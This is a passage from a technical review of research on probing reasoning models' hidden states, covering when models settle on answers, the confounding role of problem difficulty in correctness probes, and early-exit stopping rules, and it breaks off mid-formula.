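The selection rule favours that outcome, because a single linear setting in the top ten is enough. If the hidden layer made no difference, the top ten would include a linear setting about 98% of the time. It included none in nine cases, so the hidden layer probably helped in those. A linear probe can read much of the information, but perhaps not all of it.

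### Results on the same dataset

Zhang and colleagues tested each probe on new problems from the dataset it was trained on. They report an AUROC above 0.7 in every case, although their transfer table gives 0.67 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on KnowLogic. The probes did better on mathematics than on logic, and generally better for larger models. The AUROC was above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME.

The AIME result comes from very few problems. AIME 2025 has 30, and after the researchers discarded traces longer than 30,000 tokens, 25 problems with 104 intermediate answers remained for the 32-billion-parameter model. Answers from the same trace tend to be right or wrong together, so the effective sample size is closer to 25 than to 104. The discarded traces were also the longest, where a reliable signal for stopping would be most useful.

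Between 68% and 84% of the training answers on MATH were correct, depending on the model, compared with 26% to 55% on AIME. The AIME probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an accuracy of 85%, but its published precision and recall imply that only about 12% of the test answers were correct, so labeling every answer incorrect would have been about 88% accurate.

Calibration error was 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 cases. The exceptions were R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME (0.14), R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME (0.13) and QwQ-32B on MATH (0.13). A probe with low calibration error can still be of little use. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the calibration error was only 0.03, but the probe classified nearly every answer as correct and detected very few of the mistakes.

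### Transfer to other datasets

If the probes detect a general property of correct answers, they should also work on datasets they were not trained on. The table gives AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with calibration error in brackets.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
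| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes transferred between GSM8K and MATH with almost no loss. The prompt probes in the previous section transferred less well for another distilled model, where a probe trained on MATH fell to 0.52 on GSM8K. Probes trained on mathematics did poorly on logic, where the GSM8K probe was only slightly better than chance. Surprisingly, the probe trained on logic ranked AIME answers as well as the probe trained on AIME, which scored 0.80, but this could be luck because there were only about 38 correct answers from 30 problems.

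All three transferred probes were poorly calibrated on AIME, likely in part because correct answers were much rarer there. In this model's training data, 71% of the GSM8K answers and 77% of the MATH answers were correct, compared with about 12% in the AIME test. A probe trained on mostly correct answers tends to give probabilities that are too high when most answers are wrong, even if it ranks them well. A 90% threshold set on MATH would probably accept many wrong answers on AIME. Recalibrating on a small labelled sample of the new problems could correct the probabilities, but it would not improve the ranking.

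### Predicting an answer before the model states it

Zhang and colleagues also asked how early in a chunk a probe can predict whether the next answer will be correct. They split each chunk into paragraphs, labeled each paragraph with the correctness of the next answer, and trained a probe on the hidden states at the end of each paragraph. They used R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the MATH dataset.

Accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of the chunk. It was 14 percentage points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower at the halfway point and 5 points lower at 95%. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths. The researchers conclude that hidden states contain information about an answer before the model writes it.

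The model's precision and recall on MATH imply that about 70% of its test answers were correct. Always predicting "correct" would therefore match or beat the probe's accuracy over the first half of the chunk, which weakens this conclusion. AUROC is a better measure here, and it also rose towards the answer.

The other problem is that about 85% of the test chunks followed an earlier answer in the same trace, since the test set had 3,380 chunks from 491 problems. When a model has already found 42 and starts to check it, the next answer will usually be 42 again. A probe can then predict whether the next answer is correct by assessing the previous one, without any information about what comes next. Testing only the first chunk of each trace would rule this out.

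### Reasoning models and chat models

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning traces strengthens the correctness signal. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from the same family as R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and it did much worse on MATH than the reasoning model's probe. The chat model writes one short solution per problem, so they used the hidden state at the end of its response. To make the comparison closer, they also scored the reasoning model's probe on final answers alone.

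This comparison changes the text as well as the model. A final answer in a long trace has often been checked several times, and the text shows whether those checks agreed, while a short solution contains no such record. The chat model also supplied less training data, with one example per problem and at most 1,000 in total, compared with 6,259 from the reasoning model. Either difference could account for some of the gap. Feeding the same written solutions through both models, and training on equal numbers of examples, would show how much of the gap remains.

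Results from other chat models also weaken the claim. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the last token of complete solutions to 100 MATH500 problems and tested them on 200 others. The AUROC was 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. For models without reasoning training, it was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.96 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gap between the two 7B models agrees with Zhang and colleagues, but the models without reasoning training differ more from each other than from the reasoning model. Reasoning training is therefore not necessary for a strong signal, and how it affects the signal's strength is still unknown.

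### Forecasts from the first tokens

Other researchers have tried to predict a trace's final outcome from its opening, before any intermediate answer appears. Afzal and Chechik (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, found that a probe could predict the success of step-by-step reasoning before the model generated any tokens, and that hidden states from later steps did not always improve the prediction. If so, a probe that works after a few tokens may be using information already in the prompt's hidden states.

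David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B attempt 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH once each, with a limit of 512 tokens. A probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct from the last-layer hidden states of the four most recent tokens. Its AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens and stayed near 0.8 for roughly the first 100. The best predictor that used only next-token entropy and text length reached 0.59 at eight tokens. David describes the result as an early "internal self-assessment of success".

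Difficulty alone explains much of this score. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so about 73% of its successes were easy problems and 82% of its failures were hard ones. A classifier that used only the easy or hard label would rank a random success above a random failure 60% of the time, rank it below 5% of the time, and tie them otherwise. Counting each tie as half correct gives an AUROC of about 0.77.

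David's probe beat that rule and also worked within each group, with an AUROC of 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. But each group combines two of the dataset's five difficulty levels and covers many topics, so the probe could still have detected finer differences in difficulty.

The 512-token limit also complicates the result. It cut off 566 of the 1,500 traces, and about 620 of the answers were wrong. If most of the unfinished traces counted as wrong, the probe was largely predicting whether the problem had a short solution.

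Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence…*, had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attempt 200 AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens and trained probes to predict whether the reasoning would finish in time. The probes predicted finishing rather than correctness, but the two were closely related, with 90.3% of the finished traces and 6.6% of the unfinished ones giving the right answer. The model always chose its most probable next token, which its developers advise against because it can cause repetition, so this setting may explain some of the unfinished traces.

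After 50 tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.615, compared with 0.541 for a predictor that used entropy, repetition and token count. At 150 tokens, the best of the 28 layers reached 0.608. Across nine positions between 50 and 300 tokens, the probe's AUROC was on average 0.035 higher than the other predictor's (p = 0.063). Oladri and colleagues call this a modest signal that 200 problems are too few to confirm. They also replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, which makes a useless predictor look slightly better than chance.

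They did not compare the probe with a difficulty baseline, but their figures allow a rough one. AIME problems tend to get harder from number 1 to number 15. In an earlier run on the same problems, 41 of the 87 unfinished traces came from numbers 11 to 15, compared with 18 of the 113 finished ones. Oladri and colleagues stress that problem number explains less than 19% of the variation in whether traces finished. Still, predicting from only whether a problem was among the last five would give an AUROC of about 0.66, which is higher than the probe's score at any position.

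### Separating progress from difficulty

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why these AUROCs cannot settle the question. AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt. Some pairs come from the same problem and the rest from different problems, so

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between,

where λ is the share of pairs from the same problem. A score that depends only on the problem gives every attempt at that problem the same value, so its AUROC_within is exactly 0.5. Its AUROC_between can be very high. For example, with λ = 0.05 and AUROC_between = 0.87, the pooled value is about 0.85, even though the score contains nothing about how a particular attempt is going. With one attempt per problem, as in the studies by David and by Oladri and colleagues, λ is zero and the within-problem part cannot be measured at all.

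Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct, using 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 problems. The predictor for each solution was the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, usually just one other attempt. It reached an AUROC of 0.873, as good as many published probes, without using the text of the question or the trace.

A direct test requires many attempts at each problem. Bulut used public data with 256 attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems and rebuilt David's probe on the first four tokens. The within-problem test used the 22 problems with enough successes and failures.

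*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a similar test on Ouro, a family of small models that pass each token through the same layers four times. The questions were synthetic logic puzzles and GSM8K problems, with several sampled answers to each. The probe read only the opening tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The table shows the main results of both studies, with 95% intervals for the within-problem scores. Bulut's baseline is the success rate of the problem's other attempts. Kirin's baseline combines features of the question with the probabilities of the generated tokens.

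| Model and task | Tokens read | Probe, all problems | Baseline, all problems | Probe, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH (Bulut) | 4 | 0.849 | 0.981 | 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) |
| Ouro-RLTT, logic (Kirin) | 48 | 0.683 | 0.681 | 0.740 (0.636 to 0.831) |
| Ouro-RLTT, GSM8K (Kirin) | 96 | 0.632 | 0.620 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, logic (Kirin) | 32 | 0.653 | 0.689 | 0.57 (0.46 to 0.67) |

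In Bulut's data, the probe scored almost the same as David's across problems, but within problems it was no better than chance at any of the ten positions up to 512 tokens. Its score across problems fell quickly, to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 after 32. Bulut's explanation is that the first few hidden states still carry information from the prompt, which later text displaces.

This is strong evidence about the first few tokens, but it does not fully explain David's result, where the AUROC stayed near 0.8 for much longer. The two studies used different models, and David's 512-token limit made correctness depend on length. A probe trained across all problems could also miss a weak signal within individual problems. Bulut checked for this by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training. The within-problem AUROC was still at chance after four tokens and rose to 0.556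 after 32. When Bulut fitted a separate probe to each problem, three of the 22 had a clear signal. In two of these, the successful attempts were four to six times as long as the failed ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

Kirin's logic result shows that an early signal can contain information about more than difficulty. Between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 test pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. Across all 237 available pairs, it succeeded in 76% of those where the wrong answer reached a conclusion first and in 52% of the others. The probe therefore seems to detect the start of a hurried answer, and a predictor based on the visible words does about as well. For GSM8K and the second Ouro model, the intervals include chance.

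The evidence from complete traces is mixed. Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared the probe's error scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, wrong solutions scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below the 0.96 the same model's probe reached across problems. For the distilled DeepSeek model, wrong solutions scored 0.30 standard deviations lower, but only 14 problems were usable and the difference was not statistically significant. They also found that a probe on the first reasoning step predicts success, with an AUROC of 0.79 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.69 for the distilled model, but this result had no within-problem control.

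Difficulty also cannot explain success at choosing among several solutions to one problem, because it is the same for all of them. In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) subtracted the hidden states at the start of each attempt's reasoning from those at the end and measured how close the result was to the average for past successes. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model made 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. A majority vote among all 64 was right on 56.7% of the problems, while a vote among only the 16 closest to past successes was right on 70.0%, a gain of four problems out of 30. Liang and colleagues highlight this result from several models and settings, so it probably overstates the typical gain. Yuan and colleagues had less success using their probe to pick one of 12 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B. Its picks were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random picks and 75% for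 a majority vote.

Zhang and colleagues' original result falls between these cases, because their probes read the hidden states after an answer has appeared. Their traces contain several answers per problem, but the AUROC pools answers from all problems, so it mostly compares answers to different problems. If the 104 AIME answers for the 32-billion-parameter model were spread evenly over its 25 problems, only about 3% of all pairs would come from the same problem. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, an even spread would give about 0.2%. A probe could therefore reach a high AUROC by recognising either hard problems or wrong answers. The rise in accuracy just before an answer appears suggests that the probes use some information about the answer itself, since the problem's difficulty does not change within a chunk. Bulut predicts that proper controls will substantially reduce the reported scores,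 but did not test this on intermediate answers.

Comparing right and wrong answers within a single trace would hold difficulty fixed, but if the model usually moves from wrong answers to right ones, a probe that only tracks how far the trace has progressed will also do well. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that controls for both difficulty and progress by comparing successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same question at the same relative point in the reasoning.

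## When the model has settled on an answer

Correctness probes predict whether an intermediate answer is right, while other probes predict which answer the model will eventually give, right or wrong. For a strong model, the two predictions usually agree because most of its answers are correct, but they disagree when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

### Settled and correct

Suppose a question has options A to D and the correct one is C, but the model recalls a wrong fact and favours B throughout its trace. After one sentence, a probe for the model's answer might assign 0.95 to B. Its training label is B, so the penalty is only −log 0.95, or about 0.05. For the same hidden states, a correctness probe has the label "incorrect", so if it assigned 0.95 to "correct", its penalty would be −log 0.05, or about 3.0. It can correctly assign a low probability only if something in the hidden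 states distinguishes this mistake from accurate recall.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, observed this separation in Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They trained a probe to predict the model's own final answers. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time.

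Models often settle on a wrong option early. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option that the model eventually chose ranked first by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed there. But an option can rank first without much confidence. Before the reasoning began, the correct option had an average score of only 0.285, and the wrong option 0.268.

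A developer who only wants shorter traces needs a probe that detects whether the model has settled on an answer. If the model will give the same answer whatever it writes next, stopping immediately saves tokens without reducing accuracy. Passing doubtful questions to a person or a stronger model requires a probe that predicts whether the answer is correct.

### Attention probes on multiple-choice questions

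In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 of the hardest GPQA questions.

Their attention probe reads the hidden states of all tokens so far and learns which ones to weight most. In its simplest form, it computes

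a_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k) and c = Σ_j a_j h_j,

where h_j is the hidden state of token j, q is a learned vector and a_j is the token's weight. If three tokens have q·h values of 0, 0 and 2, their weights are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. A linear function then turns the weighted average c into one score per option, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on random prefixes of each trace, with the model's final letter as the label, so that it would work at any point in the reasoning. They trained one probe per layer and tested them on 528 held-out MMLU questions. The best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the model's final letter with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in a trace. A linear probe on a single token's hidden state reached only 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

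They conclude that no single token reliably holds the answer throughout a trace. The linear probe used the training settings that worked best for the attention probe, so tuning it separately might have narrowed the gap. The 88% is also slightly too high, because they compared layers and training settings by accuracy on the test questions.

They also trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28%. They take this as evidence that the probe reads information from the model instead of working out the answers itself, but the check cannot show that. Random labels on the training questions carry no information about new questions, so any probe trained on them would fail, even one powerful enough to solve exam questions on its own. Forced answers are better evidence because they require no trained probe, and they were also accurate from the start of the trace on MMLU.

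### Recall questions and hard questions

To find out when a reader could tell which answer was coming, Boppana and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a monitor. They gave it each prefix and told it to infer the answer from the text without solving the question, or to return "N/A" if the text did not yet favour an option. On MMLU, where many questions only require recalling a fact, the probe and the forced answers became accurate long before the monitor did. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

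The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the text continues as if the question were open although the answer is already decodable. They measured this by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The benchmarks differed much less for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227. Two curves that rise in parallel have a slope difference of zero even if one is always higher, so a low value does not mean that the monitor was as accurate as the probe.

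The monitor's instructions explain some of the gap on MMLU. A capable reader could guess the answer to many recall questions from the question alone, but the monitor was not allowed to, and each "N/A" it gave counted as a failed prediction.

MMLU and GPQA-Diamond differ in more than difficulty, and the GPQA-Diamond results come from probes trained on MMLU. Comparing models on the same MMLU questions avoids both problems. The probe's average accuracy was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, 64% for the 7-billion version, 73% for the 32-billion version and 88% for the full model. The questions are easier for the larger models, which generally settled on an answer earlier. But probe training was unstable for some of the distilled models, so part of the difference may come from the probes.

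### Whether "wait" marks a change

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B reconsidered their reasoning less often when the probe was confident throughout, which suggests that words such as "wait" are not only a habit of style. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step in which the model backtracked, had a new insight or questioned its earlier reasoning. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. Such steps made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS-120B, the shares were 5.3% and 9.6%.

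According to the paper's abstract, these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but in the figures they are only about half as common in the confident traces. Difficulty may explain even this difference, since harder questions probably lead to both lower confidence and more expressions of doubt.

Boppana and colleagues also tested whether the words and the shifts occur close together. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to question its reasoning in the ten steps after a 20-point shift in the probe's top probability as in stretches without a shift. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the pattern appeared on MMLU (59% after a shift against 35% without one) and reversed on GPQA-Diamond, and other window sizes and thresholds changed the results considerably. A single "wait" is therefore a poor indicator that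 the model's answer is changing.

### Stopping when the answer probe is confident

The probe outputs one of four letters, so its answer can also replace the rest of the reasoning. Generation stops once the probe's probability for one option reaches a chosen threshold, and the system returns that option. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the researchers work, gives results for a 95% threshold.

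| Result | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved, DeepSeek-R1 | 67.7% | 33.4% |
| Tokens saved, GPT-OSS-120B | 61.3% | 26.1% |
| Share of original accuracy kept, DeepSeek-R1 | 96.7% | 100.8% |
| Share of original accuracy kept, GPT-OSS-120B | 94.9% | 98.2% |

The savings on the harder benchmark are about half as large. The apparent gain for DeepSeek-R1 is about one of the 157 test questions. At a threshold of 80%, it saved 50% of the tokens on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of its accuracy. So even where the text and the probe improved together, much of the trace came after the answer was available.

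Such a rule fails on one of the paper's examples, a question about what a print statement outputs in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first applied the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the resulting option rose to 90%. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer. A rule with a 90% threshold would have returned the wrong option.

### Answers that are about to be written

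Han and colleagues raise another objection to treating a successful answer probe as evidence that the model has settled on an answer. Just before a model writes a candidate's name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it. If that candidate is the final answer, the probe may only be detecting the next word.

They tested this on a synthetic puzzle with several candidate answers, using Qwen3.5-4B with its reasoning mode switched off and a prompt that asked for written reasoning. They read the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only solutions that had not yet named the right one. A probe that predicted the candidate about to be named was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe that predicted the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

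This does not explain the early predictions on MMLU. When Han and colleagues trained attention probes on Qwen3-8B's full reasoning traces, the final answer was easier to predict than the next option mentioned. Before the trace had referred to any option, the probe's accuracy was already 40 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common letter. The two experiments differ in model, task and type of probe, and an attempt to vary these separately failed because some probes did not train properly. If a probe succeeds only shortly before an answer appears, it may well be detecting the next word instead of a settled answer.

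Even a real early signal may have little influence on the model's later output. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe on hidden states computed before a model began reasoning to predict whether it would call an external tool. Steering along the probe's direction reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on model and benchmark, and the reasoning trace often included a justification for the new decision. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes could read the carry for each column of an addition problem, but swapping in hidden states from a problem with the opposite carry produced the expected sum in none of 64 tests.

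### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence p_i, based on the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence with the largest rise:

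i* = argmax_i (p_i − p_{i−1}).

If the confidence is 0.05 before any reasoning and 0.10, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.93 after the first four sentences, the largest rise is 0.76, from the second sentence to the third, so the third sentence is the boundary. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the change was usually abrupt.

The definition does not require the answer to stay fixed after the boundary. Scalena and colleagues report that it does, because confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its initial and final values in all the traces they analysed. However, they had removed traces in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The second criterion removes traces that reach the right answer and then confidently abandon it, which are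 the clearest cases of harmful overthinking.

The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model type matters more than task difficulty. This seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, but the selection also removed the questions that a model could answer from memory, and those questions produced much of the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond.

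The researchers also changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME traces by up to 5 and forced an answer. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the trace, the original answer survived in 61% of cases. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it survived in 95%. When they changed 50% of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. The second condition made it easier to keep the original answer, because the model could still read the intact reasoning before the boundary. But changing half the numbers after the boundary still altered more than a quarter of the answers, so the later text has some effect.

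### Finding the boundary during reasoning

Calculating the boundary requires the finished trace and forcing the model to answer after every sentence. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained an attention probe to classify each sentence from the hidden states of recent sentences. The three classes were no confident answer, a confident answer that the model later changes, and the final answer. They trained the probe only on MATH-500 and counted the boundary as found when it predicted "final answer" twice in a row.

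On new MATH-500 problems, they report detection rates of 92% for GPT-OSS-20B, 98% for Qwen3-14B and 62% for Gemma. These rates appear to include every trace in which the probe fired at any time after the boundary, although they describe detection as a prediction within two sentences of it. The rates of detection, early firing and missed boundaries add up to about 100%, so late predictions can't have been counted separately. The probe fired on the exact sentence in 27% of GPT-OSS-20B's traces and 4% of Qwen3-14B's, with median delays of 9% and 19% of the trace. On the other datasets, it fired too early in up to 21% of traces.

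A stricter early-exit rule requires more consecutive predictions before stopping. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, stopping at the first prediction kept 89% of the full accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five in a row kept 98% of the accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. Since the full accuracy was about 80%, the stricter rule lost less than two percentage points.

On datasets it was not trained on, the probe saved 25% of the tokens on AIME 2025, 35% on GPQA-Diamond and 6% on ZebraLogic. The small saving on ZebraLogic was not worth the drop in accuracy from 97% to 86%. The probe did better than cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length, which was the only other stopping method in the comparison.

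### What the later text does

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. They found expressions of doubt about equally often on both sides of the boundary. For example, around 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" on each side. *First Try Matters* (2025) supports a similar view. In traces from eight reasoning models on five mathematics datasets, reflection after a model had stated an answer mostly confirmed that answer. Cutting this reflection short saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by no more than 2.9%.

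The text after a model settles on an answer looks more redundant in hindsight than it would while the model is still reasoning. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) describe a trace in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the wrong forced answer, 37, at ten consecutive checks 64 tokens apart, and later reached the correct answer, 46. Someone who knows the ending can mark the model as settled near the change to 46, but a rule applied during the reasoning could easily have stopped at 37. The definition in *Drop the Act* (2026) has the same problem. It labels all steps after the first correct forced answer "performative", so the correction that first produces the right answer can never count as later text.

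Mo and colleagues counted how often stopping on a stable answer would have prevented the model from changing it. Under a rule that required 12 matching forced answers, this happened in 216 cases, about one stop in ten. Continuing corrected a wrong answer in 155 of these cases, replaced one wrong answer with another in 45, and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 16. Some of these answers were probably never settled, since rewording the request for an answer in the first tenth of a trace changed the result 54% of the time.

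Vitenko tested stopping Qwen3-1.7B once four forced answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points compared with letting the model continue. Ending the reasoning there but letting the model write its final response lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points (95% interval 0.5 to 7.3). Most of the apparent benefit of continuing therefore came from the final response, and a smaller part from further reasoning. Goodfire notes that if only accuracy matters, a model may have good reason to continue even when it is confident.

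*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) provides evidence for both readings. It took 379 points in traces where the forced answer was already correct and generated four new continuations from each. At 348 of these points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. Where the original trace had ended in a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the correct one, compared with 98.0% elsewhere.

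At 90 of the points, the researchers then inserted a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct only 32.2% of the time, but 93.6% of full continuations still ended with the correct answer, almost the same as without the insertion. The later text therefore corrected most of the wrong answers, although it had changed little when nothing was wrong. Recovery was probably easier than it would be from the model's own mistake, because the sound reasoning remained just above the inserted sentence.

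## Stopping early on a probe's signal

A developer can use a correctness probe to end the reasoning early. The system scores each intermediate answer as it appears, stops at the first score that reaches a threshold, and returns that answer. If no score reaches the threshold, the model finishes its trace as usual. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, write the rule as

τ = min { t ≥ 1 : s_t ≥ λ },

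where s_t is the score at checkpoint t, λ is the threshold and τ is the checkpoint at which the reasoning stops.

Suppose a trace of 3,000 tokens contains four intermediate answers, after 600, 1,100, 1,700 and 2,300 tokens, and the probe scores them 0.42, 0.71, 0.88 and 0.93. With a threshold of 0.85, the system stops at the third answer and saves 1,300 tokens (43%). With a threshold of 0.90, it continues to the fourth and saves 700 (23%). If the answer was already correct at 1,100 tokens, the system generates more tokens than it needs with either threshold. If the third answer is wrong and the fourth corrects it, the system gets the question wrong with the lower threshold.

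Even a well-calibrated probe needs a threshold chosen for the stopping rule, because calibration describes averages over all answers, while the rule returns the first answer that scores above the threshold. A trace with more wrong answers has more chances for one of them to score too high and be returned. Each kind of score also needs its own threshold. Wang and colleagues found that the value needed for a given error rate varied widely between stopping signals.

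The rule also saves no computation on problems the model cannot solve, because their scores should stay low until the trace ends. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second threshold that rises as the reasoning goes on, and stop the trace if its score falls below it. This risks stopping the model on a problem it would have solved later.

### A test on stored traces

Zhang and colleagues tested the basic rule with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, using a probe trained on other MATH problems and a limit of 10,000 tokens per trace. Without early exit, the model's accuracy was 88.6%. A threshold of 0.90 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 gave 24% fewer tokens and an accuracy of 88.2%, a drop of about two problems out of 500.

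Stopping on the probe's signal at a threshold of 0.80 gave 87.4% accuracy. A fixed cut-off, which ends every trace after the same number of intermediate answers, gave about 82.5% using a similar number of tokens.

Stopping early can change which questions a model answers correctly even when accuracy stays the same. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) call a question lost if the model would have answered it correctly with full reasoning but does not with early exit. The drop in accuracy is the share of lost questions minus the share gained by stopping before the model abandons a correct answer. If a stopping rule loses ten questions and gains ten others, accuracy is unchanged, but the users who asked the lost questions get wrong answers where full reasoning would have given them correct ones.

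### What a live system must add

Zhang and colleagues cut the traces after the model had finished them, so their savings are estimates. Their method of splitting a trace into chunks can also require later text. A live system has to detect a stopping point from the text so far, read the hidden state there, and get the model to state an answer. Its developer also has to choose the threshold before seeing the test problems.

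Scoring a hidden state takes very little computation, because the model has already produced the state and a linear probe needs only a few thousand multiplications. Forcing the model to answer partway through its reasoning can take much more. In an example from Dong and colleagues, Qwen3-32B reasons for 1,060 tokens about the ages of two people. When forced to answer after 0, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 tokens, it gives 99, 99, 112, 119, 109 and 109. The correct answer is 109. Each forced answer takes four or five tokens, so a system that requests one at all six points and then stops generates 796 tokens instead of 1,065.

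If the serving software does not keep its earlier computations, however, the model must process the reasoning so far again for each forced answer and each time it resumes. In this example, that adds about 3,300 input tokens to save 269 output tokens. Input tokens are usually cheaper than output tokens, but not always by enough to offset the extra input. A hidden-state probe avoids most of this extra input because it needs only one forced answer, when the system stops.

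*SpecExit* (2025) reports that methods based on repeated trial answers shorten the text without a matching reduction in response time. In a test with Qwen3-8B, however, Dong and colleagues found that average response time fell in proportion to the number of generated tokens when the software reused its earlier computations.

### Forced answers as labels

The stopping rule in *LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) scores the model's hidden state only when the model produces "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". To label the training examples, the researchers cut each trace just before one of these cue words, forced the model to answer and compared its answer with the correct one.

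These labels match the decision the system has to make. A model may have done every necessary calculation before it states a result, in which case the forced answer will already be correct. The method also needs no second model to find intermediate answers in the text.

The LYNX probe is a small neural network that reads three layers, two in the middle of the model and the last. Akgül and colleagues trained one probe per model on MATH problems and used it unchanged on all other datasets. For the smallest model, they used 2,800 problems for training and another 1,400 to set the threshold.

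### A threshold from conformal prediction

Akgül and colleagues set the threshold with split conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores on a separate calibration set into a cut-off with a known error rate. They take the calibration cues at which the forced answer was correct and compute

s = 1 − p

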